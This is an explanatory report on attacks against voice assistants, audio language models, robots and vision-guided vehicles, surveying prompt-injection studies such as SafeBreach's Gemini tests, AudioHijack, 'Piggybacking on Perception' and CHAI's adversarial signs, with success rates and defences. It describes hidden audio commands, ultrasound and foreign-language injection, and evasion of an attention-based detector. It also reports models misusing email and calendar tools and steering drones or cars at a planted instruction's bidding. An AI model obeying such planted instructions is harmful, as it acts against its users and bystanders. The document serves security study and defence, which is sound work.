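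Speaker verification and liveness detection would not have helped, because the "yes" came from the right person, speaking live to the device. The software failed because its record of the conversation differed from what the user had heard. A safer system would accept a "yes" only in answer to a question it had spoken aloud, in a language the user understood. It could also ask the user to name the action, since someone who has to say "open the window" knows what they are approving.

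SafeBreach told Google about the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for malicious text, had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026, including demonstrations, but did not report how often the complete attack worked. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks against real victims.

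A classifier can miss a message worded differently from those it was trained to catch. SafeBreach recommended keeping track of every channel between the assistant and the user, including text the user may not notice.

Google requires a PIN for voice commands that open windows, and SafeBreach does not explain why a "yes" was enough in its test. Google imposes the rule when it certifies a product, so an uncertified test set-up might have lacked the PIN. If so, a certified window would have been harder to open.

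### What the checks cost

Some owners have lost voice control of their locks because of the PIN requirement. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that they currently cannot lock or unlock doors by voice through Google Home because of the switch to Gemini and a problem with the PIN. In a Google forum thread, *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, one user went back to the older Google Assistant on a phone and watch until Gemini could control such devices.

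Apple's rule also annoys people whose hands are busy. In *Siri fails to control Schlage Encode Plus when iPhone locked* (2026), an owner complains that Siri will not operate a door lock until they unlock the phone. In *Issue with Siri, HomeKit, Garage door, and needing to unlock iPhone first* (2023), a rider wants to open the garage without taking the phone out of a trouser pocket. Another user suggests a custom shortcut that can run while the phone is locked. If that works, it removes the protection against anyone who knows or overhears the phrase. These are individual complaints and do not show how many owners try to get around the checks.

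Confirmation can become useless if an assistant asks for it too often. If it asked before every action, a household that makes 20 requests a day would have to say "yes" 7,300 times a year, nearly always to something it wanted. People would soon answer without listening, which would make them less likely to notice a strange question. In the household tests by Esposito and colleagues, the Echo announced each new Bluetooth connection aloud. Half of the people worked out what had happened, but none of them suspected an attack.

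An assistant can ask fewer questions by using other evidence. Google's instructions let a device maker skip the PIN when an electronic key fob is near the door. An owner who arrives with the fob can open the door by voice alone, while a recording played when the owner is away would still need the PIN. The fob would not stop a recording played while the owner is asleep with the keys in the hall.

### Email and money

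These limits matter more as assistants become able to spend money and contact people. Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* says that Alexa+ can buy tickets, request rides and book services from other companies. The outside company emails the customer after the order and handles any problems. That email is less useful than a question before the order. But confirming every purchase would mean more questions, since Amazon says that customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the original version, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

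An assistant should check a command more strictly when a mistake could do more harm or the owner could not undo it. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from an unintended speaker. A $20 order that the owner can return for free would cost almost nothing on average. A $2,000 transfer that the bank cannot reverse would cost an average of $2 per request, which would justify asking the owner to unlock a phone each time.

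The harm an email could do is harder to estimate because a message can reveal private information or trick its recipient. An owner could catch a strange message by hearing it in full before it was sent, but few people would listen patiently to a long one. Showing the message on a screen would help, but a driver cannot safely read it. According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, owners have to turn on two lock-screen settings and a separate one for sensitive notifications before Gemini can read and reply to messages on a locked phone.

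Standing instructions are another problem because the owner approves them once and the assistant then acts on them repeatedly. Chain Store Age reported in 2026 that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can buy an item automatically at a set price. In SafeBreach's demonstration, the user said "yes" once and unknowingly approved a standing instruction to read messages every day. An assistant could require a passcode or fingerprint to set up such an instruction and show the owner a list of those still running.

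## Voice agents that take instructions from recordings

Voice agents such as Alexa+ and Gemini are assistants that people speak to, built on language models and able to use tools such as email or web search. People also give them recordings to transcribe or summarize, such as meetings or long voice messages. If a voice message includes the words "send me your calendar", the agent should mention the request in its summary but not send the calendar. Researchers have found several ways to make models follow instructions in recordings instead.

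### Requests and recordings in one sequence

In early voice agents, a speech recogniser turned sound into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read it aloud. This chain was slow and lost everything about the sound that the words did not capture, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2026 study of attacks on audio language models. Those models take in sound directly.

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. An audio language model converts sound into lists of the same kind and places them in the same sequence. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe the result with a formula that simplifies to

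reply = M(T ‖ S)

Here T is the text, S is the sound, ‖ means joining them end to end, and M is the language model, which predicts each word of the reply from the whole sequence. Developers can insert markers to show where the sound begins and ends. But the model learns from examples how to treat the sound between them, and no separate program stops it from following an instruction there.

A rule against obeying any instruction in audio would not work, because in a spoken conversation the user's requests are audio too. Somebody might play a voicemail to an agent and ask, "What does she want?" The model receives both voices as audio and has to infer which one is giving it orders.

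The wake word and the fixed list of commands gave older assistants some protection. A recording had to contain "Alexa" or reach a device that was already awake, and then match a programmed command. A recording that a user gives a voice agent needs no wake word, because the user has already started the conversation. The agent also accepts any wording and can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed in advance.

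### When the user is the victim

Hiding instructions in a recording is a form of prompt injection, the technique that steered Gemini through phone notifications in SafeBreach's tests.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, for instance to get dangerous advice. A jailbreaker controls the whole conversation and has no reason to hide. An attacker who plants an instruction in a recording controls only the recording, does not know what the user will ask, and has to hide the instruction from the user.

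Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not obviously help against prompt injection, because the planted action can be ordinary. Emailing someone the user's calendar, for example, breaks no rule about dangerous content and is harmful only because the user never asked for it.

Early research on audio attacks mostly concerned jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues compared their work with nine earlier attacks and found only one, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, that targeted the user.

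### The 2023 demonstration

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, first tried adding the instruction directly to the material, for example as speech in a recording. This did not work on the two open models they used. They then used full knowledge of the model to compute changes to recordings. When a user asked PandaGPT, a chatbot that accepts sound and images, to describe one of these recordings, it replied with a phishing message, which lures people to a fraudulent website. Another recording instructed the chatbot to mention Italy, and it did so in its answers.

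A planted instruction can outlast the reply in which it first appears, because a chatbot works from the whole conversation so far. If x₁ is the user's first question together with the recording, y₁ the chatbot's reply and x₂ the next question, then

second reply = M(x₁ ‖ y₁ ‖ x₂)

If an instruction from the recording ends up in y₁, it becomes part of the conversation and can influence every later answer, even if the user never mentions the recording again.

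These were a few examples, reported without success rates. The researchers did not try to make the alterations hard to hear, and the user could read the planted instruction in the chatbot's first reply.

### Plain speech

Spoken instructions that had failed on the 2023 models worked on some later ones, which understand speech much better. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested five models without making hidden changes to the sound. In one test, the user typed a question while the audio contained a different spoken question. A model counted as resisting if it did not follow the spoken question.

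The share of attempts resisted differed by more than 90 percentage points between the best and worst models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio was among the weakest on this test, and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal did well. The ranking changed with the task. When the researchers instead inserted prejudiced speech about men or women to see whether it would bias the answers, GPT-4o-audio was almost unaffected.

Models that followed instructions better in general tended to resist planted instructions less. This makes sense, since a model trained to do what it is told needs some further reason to ignore a clear request. Models that refused harmful requests more reliably also resisted planted instructions better, which suggests that safety training may help. But both trends come from five models, so a single unusual model could change either one.

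### AudioHijack

A listener would notice a plainly spoken instruction, so Chen and colleagues set out to hide instructions in recordings that would sound normal to the user. The instructions were also meant to work whatever the user asked. The researchers computed the changes to the audio using full knowledge of openly published models, and named the method AudioHijack. They presented the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

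They tested 13 open models and tried to produce six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the recording was empty or that the model could not hear it
- refusing an ordinary request
- stating a falsehood as fact
- passing on a malicious link
- adopting a different character, such as a pirate
- using a tool without permission

The researchers tested each recording with 100 typed or spoken requests that they had not used in preparing it. Average success across the six kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. An attempt succeeded only if the model behaved as the attacker intended, which is a stricter test than whether the planted words appeared in its reply. Two models sometimes repeated a planted falsehood and then corrected it.

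SpeechGPT, an older model, resisted much better than the others, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 units, while comparable models use more than 16,300. The researchers think this left them less room for fine alterations. The resistance therefore probably comes from a coarse representation of sound, which would also limit what the model can understand.

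They tested tool misuse on three models, giving each a web search, a file downloader, a calendar and email. The success rate for tools is a product of three shares:

success = (replies that called the tool) × (calls with correct syntax) × (correct calls that did what the attacker wanted)

The hardest task was to read the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, where the success rates for the three successive steps were 63%, 97% and 96%. Almost all the failures came at the first step, because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for permission before sending the email. This behaviour was not added as a defence against AudioHijack, but it worked better on that task than several of the defences the researchers tried.

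Phi-4-Multimodal's results also show that a model's resistance to ordinary speech may be a poor predictor of its resistance to hidden commands. The model did well against plainly spoken instructions in the tests by Hou and colleagues, yet AudioHijack's hidden commands made it misuse its tools 78% to 92% of the time.

AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026) described the altered clips as undetectable by human ears. The evidence for this is indirect, because Chen and colleagues used computed measures of sound quality and no human listeners. The alterations had at most about one seven-hundredth of the power of the recording, but that recording already included a room echo the researchers had added. A user who knew the original song might notice that it seemed to come from a different room, but would be unlikely to guess why.

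On one small model, the attack's success rate also fell with the length of the recording, from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute recording in which only a short stretch was altered. Altering a longer stretch raised it to 89%. An hour-long meeting might be harder to hijack than a voice message, but this was not tested because the researchers' hardware could not handle recordings longer than ten minutes.

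### Commercial agents and the limits of the test

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. They did not have the exact versions the companies were running, so they prepared the recordings on published models. The table shows the share of attempts that produced each misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
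|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changing character | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Voxtral-Small did better because the researchers had prepared its recordings on Voxtral-Mini. The two models process sound in the same way but use different language models, and the average across the six rows falls from 72% for Voxtral-Mini to 45% for Voxtral-Small. The malicious link attack weakened most, possibly because a link is useless unless it is exactly right. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that handle sound together with images and text, also reports that sounds made for one model seldom worked on another. Attacking an agent would be much harder if no related model had been published.

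The percentages for commercial agents also come from favourably selected recordings. For each misbehaviour, the researchers used 50 recordings that had already succeeded on a published model. The 58% for tool misuse on Microsoft's agent is the share of those recordings that also worked there, and new recordings would succeed somewhat less often.

Press coverage went further than the experiments. Christian, in *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, imagined a background video hijacking a smart speaker or a phone's assistant and opening the owner's photos and bank accounts. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* also referred to voice assistants in general. But Chen and colleagues sent their recordings straight to the models, so the alterations could not be degraded by a loudspeaker, room or microphone. They acknowledge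 in their limitations section that they did not examine phones, smart speakers or other complete products. They also defined the tools used in the experiments, so no real inbox was at risk.

The experiments better match situations where the model receives a recording as a file, such as when a user uploads a podcast and asks for a summary, or when an agent automatically processes WhatsApp voice messages. Online meetings are similar because a participant's audio can reach the model without crossing a room, though the meeting service may compress it.

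### Playing the sound across a room

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, computed noises for Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose workings they knew completely. They played the noises through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded them on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

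Noises that worked perfectly as files failed completely when played aloud, as had happened with adversarial audio made for older speech recognisers. After the researchers prepared the noise to work through a loudspeaker and microphone, the model produced the intended words in all ten attempts. The attempts were ten replies from the model rather than tests in ten different rooms, and the researchers don't report the distance or the level of background noise.

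The intended words were phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The model only had to output the text, and the researchers acknowledged that the test had no payment tool, wake-word detector or password check. Their result makes it plausible that a noise in a café could add words to a conversation with an audio language model, but it does not show that the noise could make a phone send money.

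They also designed noises to disrupt the model without making it output any chosen words. With these noises added, Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of short speech clips differed from its transcripts of the clean clips by 55% of the words on average, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. In a test across a room, the model transcribed "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino."

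### Talking over the user

An attacker may not need to know anything about the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied commands that a third party plays while the user is talking to the agent. They disguised the commands in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion, fast speech and foreign languages, and worded them to resemble a new task. They mixed the commands with users' requests and tested 11 models on the combined audio, using more than 50 simulated tools.

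| Model | Followed the planted command | Did the user's task, no attack | Did the user's task, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 93% | 41% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 50% | 83% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27% | 42% | 10% |
| Average of all 11 | 49% | 76% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ignored many planted commands because it was bad at following commands in general, which makes it look the safest of the three. It carried out only 42% of users' requests even when nobody was attacking. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro followed more of both users' requests and planted commands. Its 69% and 41% add up to more than 100%, so in some trials it must have done both the user's task and the planted one. Those may be the most dangerous cases, because a user who gets the expected answer has little reason to check what else the agent did.

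Commands in a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time on average. Most large models understand many languages. A bystander who doesn't speak the language would hear the voice clearly but not know it was giving an order. Whispered commands succeeded only 6% of the time.

In physical tests, the attacks' average success rate was 69% with the source half a metre directly in front of the device, and 28% with the source at a right angle to it. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 single trials on three models at distances of two to five metres. Twelve trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that attacks can work from beyond arm's reach.

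The researchers also attacked a finished product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate apps for the user. While a user in an office asked about the weather and a travel route, a hidden command made the phone share its live location through a map app and text the link to another phone. In a wider test with 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. Older ultrasonic attacks had mostly targeted devices that nobody was using, but here the owner's conversation kept the agent listening.

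A language model judged whether each agent in the simulated tests had followed the planted command. The researchers warn that such a judge can be biased and that the tests do not prove that every real product would carry out the same actions.

### What the defences achieved

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of defence against AudioHijack:

| Defence | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | The developer explains prompt injection to the model and gives examples | Success fell by less than 7 points, except for refusals and malicious links |
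| Self-check | The model compares its reply with the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies |
| Comparing outputs | Software hides part of the sound and measures how far the model's predictions shift | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% |
| WaveGuard, adapted | Software distorts the sound and measures the same shift | Score below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
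| Inspecting attention | Software checks whether the model relied on the recording or on the request | Precision 98%, recall 93% |
| Inspecting attention, against an attacker who knew of it | The same | Precision 90%, recall 69% |

Warnings probably fail because they are more text in the same sequence as the recording, and both influence the reply. The self-check depends on the reply looking wrong. It caught openly malicious replies more often, but almost never caught a model's false claim that it could not hear the recording or help with the request, because models often say this for ordinary reasons.

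WaveGuard had reliably detected several older attacks on speech recognisers. It normally compares two transcripts, which does not work for a model that can reply in many ways, so the researchers compared the model's internal predictions instead. That change may partly explain the poor result. The researchers also suggest that the distortions failed to remove alterations that resemble room echo.

Distortion worked much better against the noises that Sadasivan and colleagues had played through a laptop than against the original files. Any change to the recording's sampling rate stopped the attack completely, and so did compressing the recording with a neural network. The noises had already lost some precision crossing the room, so a little more damage was enough. When the model was told to ignore background noise, the attack still worked every time. A developer could reasonably distort sound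 that comes from a microphone, but should not expect the same protection for uploaded recordings. The researchers also warn that an attacker who knew about the distortion could prepare for it.

The attention check was the most successful. When a language model produces a word, it gives each earlier item in the sequence a weight, called attention, which determines how much that item influences the word. In each part of the network, the detector subtracts the weight on the user's request from the weight on the recording. For example, one part might normally give the recording 0.2 and the request 0.6, a difference of −0.4. In a hijacked model, the same part might give them 0.7 and 0.1, a difference of +0.6. A simple classifier learned to separate the two patterns.

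An attacker who knew about the check could make the attack harder to detect by weakening the recording's influence on the model, which lowered the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector then missed almost a third of attacks. As with the ultrasound detector, even with its better figures, most of its alarms would be false where attacks are rare. Assuming the test had equal numbers of normal and altered recordings, and one recording in 1,000 is hostile in ordinary use, there would be about 20 false alarms for each attack caught. The check also needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent a model over the internet generally do not have.

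Liu and colleagues designed their defence for overlapping voices. It separates the sound into a main voice and a second one, and the agent blocks the input only if the second voice is loud enough, belongs to a different person and, when transcribed, contains meaningful words. Users do not need to enrol their voices, because the defence compares the two voices with each other. Across the ten disguises, the attacks' average success rate fell from 49% to 14%.

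Foreign-language commands still succeeded 29% of the time, and ultrasonic ones 34%. The defence would do worse against a copy of the user's own voice, because the copy passes the comparison. It also blocked innocent requests when other people were talking. The false alarm rate was at most 1.5% on a bus or in a street, station or park, but it was 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room, and meetings are one of the places where people most want an agent to listen.

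The researchers suggest the agent could ask "Did you ask me to…?" in doubtful cases. That would help, but tests on Gemini got a user to agree to a question that was never spoken, so the software also has to link each "yes" to what the user heard.

### What the companies have said

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral and sent examples of the attack. In a statement to IEEE Spectrum, which Christian quotes, Microsoft described the study as testing "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". The company said that developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection. Mistral did not reply to the magazine. Liu and colleagues told the teams behind Doubao and Qwen about their attacks, but do not claim that either has confirmed or fixed the problem.

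Microsoft has a point, since an application can refuse to send an email without the user's approval even when the model has been fooled. But its response leaves developers to deal with a problem that begins inside the model. A developer who receives only the model's finished reply and tool request cannot easily tell whether the user's voice or a podcast prompted them.

Sadasivan and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, urged caution about publishing audio models openly, because their attack needed full knowledge of the model. Keeping models secret would also make AudioHijack harder. But it would not have stopped the attacks by Liu and colleagues, which worked on Gemini without any inside knowledge, and it would deprive outside researchers of the models they use to test defences such as the attention check.

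### Keeping instructions apart from recordings

Going back to the chain of separate programs would solve only part of the problem. A speech recogniser would transcribe an uploaded recording, and the application would pass the transcript to the language model labelled as material. This would remove some hidden sounds, because the recogniser would write down only the sounds it recognised as words. But an instruction in plain speech would remain in the transcript, and language models also follow instructions planted in text.

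The application would also have to trust the recogniser. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that researchers tampered with speech recognisers to add a money-transfer instruction to the end of the transcript when one particular person spoke. Four unmodified agents received the transcripts as the user's own words and made harmful transfers in a simulated bank. The recognisers rarely added the instruction for other speakers, so a developer testing them with different voices would probably find nothing wrong. Checking the voice would not help, because the right person was speaking. An attacker would first have to get a company to install the altered software, which is much harder than sending somebody a recording.

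Developers can also train a model to rank the user's request above anything in a recording. Liu and colleagues recommend combining such a ranking with voice checks and user confirmation. The ranking would suit uploaded files well, since the application knows which sound came from the file and which from the user. It helps less when a microphone picks up both, because the model first has to work out who is speaking. Amazon's older technique did this by using the voice that said the wake word as a reference, but an agent that stays in conversation without a wake word needs another way to choose the reference.

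*SoundBreak* recommends checking sound against the other information a model receives. An agent that can see its user could check whether the user's lips were moving when the command arrived, although this doesn't help with an uploaded file.

A developer can also reduce the damage without detecting planted instructions. An application that only summarises recordings does not need an email tool, and without one no recording could make it send an email. Limiting the damage is harder when a user says, "Summarise this meeting and send it to Priya," because the application then has to send email. It could set the recipient from the user's request before the model receives the recording, and refuse any other address. A planted instruction could then still change the summary Priya receives, but could not send it to a stranger.

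## Robots, cars and smart glasses that listen

The people who talk near a kitchen speaker mostly live in the home or know somebody who does. A car or robot moves among strangers, and some of them have good reason to speak to it, such as a police officer directing traffic or somebody whose foot is under the wheel. The owner may be in another building. A mistake can also cause physical harm, which can't be cancelled like an unwanted order.

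Even indoors, the person with the best claim to give a robot an order may be the one it is touching, not its owner. Lindahl (2026) describes a caregiving robot arm from Carnegie Mellon University that was tested by residents of a nearby retirement community, who did not own it. While scratching a resident's arm, the robot announced that it was slowing down and pressing harder. The resident said the pressure was still too light and asked for a little more.

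### Cars that take commands from outside

Carmakers are putting microphones on the outside of cars so that people can open the boot when their hands are full or move the car out of a tight space. In a system from the Chinese carmaker Changan, "drive out" moves the car forward and "open the trunk" opens the boot, according to iChongqing. In April 2026 Xiaomi announced that all its YU7 cars had outside microphones and that a later software update would let users order the car out of a parking space, straight ahead or to either side. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), users must first activate the digital key on their phone.

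Other developers want the car to check who is speaking. CARIAD's *Lending your car an ear*, from Volkswagen's software company, suggests calibrating outside microphones to the driver's voice. In Munich in September 2025, the German research organisation Fraunhofer showed a demonstration car that uses speaker verification to take commands only from authorised people (Fraunhofer's *The Hearing Car*). The announcement gives no error rates, and recognising a voice is hard in a noisy place such as a car park beside a main road.

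No known public report describes a passer-by commanding a car through these microphones. The most similar laboratory result is the 2017 test in which ultrasound from 10 cm away changed an Audi's navigation.

Outside microphones also pick up sounds other than words. CARIAD expects automated cars to give way as soon as they detect a siren, and Fraunhofer wants them to drive more cautiously when children are playing nearby. A car cannot learn to recognise every individual ambulance or child in advance, so it would have to respond to any siren or child it hears. A recorded siren could then make cars pull over, which would be a nuisance but usually less dangerous than ignoring a real siren.

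### When the driver gives the command

The best-documented accident involved the driver's own voice. In February 2026 the owner of a Lynk & Co car in China posted a video of the car's response to "turn off all the reading lights". The car switched off its headlights and then hit a road barrier, according to Huang (2026), in *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, called the story "concerningly believable". The company apologised and released an update that lets drivers turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand.

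Tests reported by Internet Info Agency that month found the same fault in other makers' cars, with "turn off all lights" working in moving Zeekr cars and in the Deepal S05. Tesla told drivers to park first, Xiaomi required the car to be in Park, and XPeng allowed the command only through a shortcut that the owner had set up. Zeekr later changed how its software interprets vague requests about lights.

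The driver in the Lynk & Co case would have passed every check on the speaker, because the driver was entitled to give orders, was speaking live and was addressing the car. The remedy was a rule about the state of the car, which applies equally whether a command comes from a passenger, a radio advertisement or ultrasound.

### Robots that strangers can control

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a humanoid robot, the G1, with a voice assistant based on a GPT language model. Unitree's *Voice assistant instructions* mention chat, music and physical actions. The robot can wait for a wake phrase or for somebody to press a button on the remote control. Anyone within earshot can use a wake phrase unless the maker adds a voice check, but only the person holding the remote can press the button.

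Security researchers from the firm Darknavy took over a commercially available humanoid robot in 2025 by speaking to it, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. That robot then used short-range wireless to take over a second one that was not connected to a network. The researchers also issued a hostile command. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the demonstrations took place at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, and that attackers could get in by voice or by wireless links.

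In a similar incident, Darknavy's Qu Shipei took about a minute to gain control of a Unitree humanoid, which stopped responding to its controller and rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, does not mention voice in this case. A colleague of Qu's described a remote takeover that then bypassed the official controller and drove the motors directly.

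Speech was one way into the robots' badly protected software, and once inside, the researchers no longer needed to speak. Qu's talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, covered weaknesses in radios, cloud services and the AI agents on the robots (Qu, in *Skynet Starter Kit*). Checking that the speaker was the owner might have stopped the spoken attacks, but not the others.

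These robots are weakly protected partly because many go to laboratories and schools. A robotics engineer told Qiao that makers often ship them with remote login and direct motor control switched on, to make testing easier. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before selling a car. Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Deep Robotics, maker of a four-legged robot that Darknavy had taken over in an hour, had not yet done so.

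### Glasses as a way into other machines

Smart glasses pick up the speech of everybody near the wearer. At Meta's 2025 demonstration, a chef's command started the audience's glasses. Smart glasses can also pass commands to other devices. In *From Virtual Touch to Tesla Command*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied how an attacker could use the glasses to take over a chain of devices that ends at a car, without the user being asked to confirm anything.

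The paper's title refers to touch, but speech would pose the same problem. If the glasses accept a false command and pass it to the owner's phone, it reaches the car from a device the owner has already approved. Requiring a digital key doesn't protect the car when that key is on the same phone. Each device in the chain would have to check the request again, or at least have information about how the first one checked it.

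Glasses have one advantage over robots because they rest on the wearer's face and could contain the kind of vibration sensor that people had to wear separately for VAuth, a 2017 system that checked whether the owner was speaking.

### Signs that vehicles obey

Cameras raise the same difficulty as microphones. Some experimental robots and vehicles use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and reply in words, such as "stop" or "continue". Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested whether printed signs could control those replies (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*). They describe the model as

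decision = f(p, I)

where p is the text of the operator's instructions and I is the image from the camera. A sign in the street is part of I. But the model reads its words and may treat them like the words in p, just as an audio language model may follow an instruction in a recording.

A sign that simply gave an order often failed. When the researchers showed one model a picture of pedestrians on a crossing and a sign saying "Proceed", it chose to stop. When the same word appeared in different colours, it chose to drive on. The researchers therefore used software to search for wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene, since an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see. They tested the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL, an open model.

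The table gives the share of images in which the model chose what the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover images that were not used to design the signs.

| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on the unsafe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone identifies the wrong car as a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
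| Car makes the wrong manoeuvre (road photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robotic car drives on, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robotic car drives on, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL made the wrong manoeuvre in a third of the road photographs even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes unless a sign was present. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives a slightly lower figure for drone landing, 68.1%.

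The results for the robotic car come from photographs taken by its own camera, with printed signs and varied lighting. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but still chose to proceed, citing the sign "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In a separate simulation of a drone's whole flight, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the hazardous one in 92% of runs.

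The researchers assumed that an attacker knew the instructions the operator had given the model, and they did not test a commercial self-driving car. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such signs. Better text recognition alone would not help, and Burbano and colleagues think it made GPT-4o easier to mislead than InternVL on new images. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern with planted speech.

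Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a bystander might see the sign without understanding it. Bystanders might likewise not understand the foreign-language speech used in the tests on voice agents.

Signs and loudspeakers near a machine are part of its surroundings, not its users. An application that summarises recordings can treat everything in a file as material to report, but a car has to obey some of what it sees, including stop signs and people directing traffic around roadworks. Burbano and colleagues point to online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling to respond to such workers. Preventing the car's model from reading text would make this problem worse.

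### Different powers for different speakers

Burbano and colleagues reject the idea of simply authenticating whoever gives an instruction. That works in a household, where few people are permitted to give instructions, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone. Their university nevertheless says the group will explore ways to authenticate written instructions and to check that an instruction fits the robot's mission. Authentication could still help with a limited set of people, such as police officers, if the vehicle had another rule for everyone else.

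A more flexible approach is to give owners, guests and bystanders different powers. The car-software company Cerence has proposed guest access for delivery drivers, who would open the boot by speaking a one-time code word (Hamerich, in *Advancing and Expanding the Driver Experience with Exterior Vehicle Interaction*). Several carmakers were trying out the system with the aim of putting it in new cars as early as 2026, but Cerence published no test results with this description.

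A delivery robot might let a bystander ask it to move aside or say who owns it, but not order it to hand over a parcel. The maker would have to list the permitted requests in advance, and the list is harder to enforce when a language model accepts any wording. The rule is safest in the software that controls the motors or the parcel lock, where no wording can change it.

Roles also cover only orders, not claims about the world. A false police label on a civilian vehicle misled the drone searching for a police car without telling it to do anything. "Safe to land" is likewise a claim about a roof. However well a robot checks who is entitled to command it, it also has to compare such claims with its other evidence. Burbano and colleagues recommend judging whether an instruction suits the machine's surroundings, physical state and mission, but they did not build or test such a check. A simple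 version already in use is the rule against turning off the headlights of a moving car.

### Keys and second senses

Xiaomi requires a digital key as a second factor in addition to the sound itself. Cerence's design goes further by keeping the outside system inactive until a physical or digital key is within a few feet. If the owner spent half an hour a day that close to the car, the system would accept commands for about 2% of the day.

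Requiring a nearby key protects a parked car whose owner is away, but not one whose owner is standing next to it. In April 2026 the owner of an Aito M7 complained in a video that somebody else could open the locked car's tailgate while the owner stood beside it with the key. Many commenters replied that this was a normal convenience feature, Internet Info Agency reported. No voice command was involved, but the weakness is the same, because a nearby key shows that the owner is close but not who made the request. For an action such as driving out of a parking space, the car could also check the speaker's voice or ask for a tap on the phone.

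A robot with a camera could check commands by sight as well as sound, for instance by confirming that somebody in view is speaking to it. Suppose each check wrongly accepts 5% of false commands and rejects 5% of genuine ones, and their errors are independent. If a command must pass both checks, the robot accepts 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of false commands but rejects 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of genuine ones. If passing either check is enough, it accepts 9.75% of false commands and rejects 0.25% of genuine ones.

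Requiring a machine's microphones and cameras to agree suits commands that set it moving, but for warnings, either one should be enough. Fraunhofer gives cars microphones because sound can reveal children around a corner, where no camera can see them. A car that waited for its camera to confirm the sound would lose that benefit.

The errors would not be independent in an attack, because somebody could stand in front of a robot, holding up a sign and moving their lips while a loudspeaker played the owner's voice. Burbano and colleagues suggest a filter that examines the image and the model's text output together, but this too is only a proposal.

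### A stop that anyone can speak

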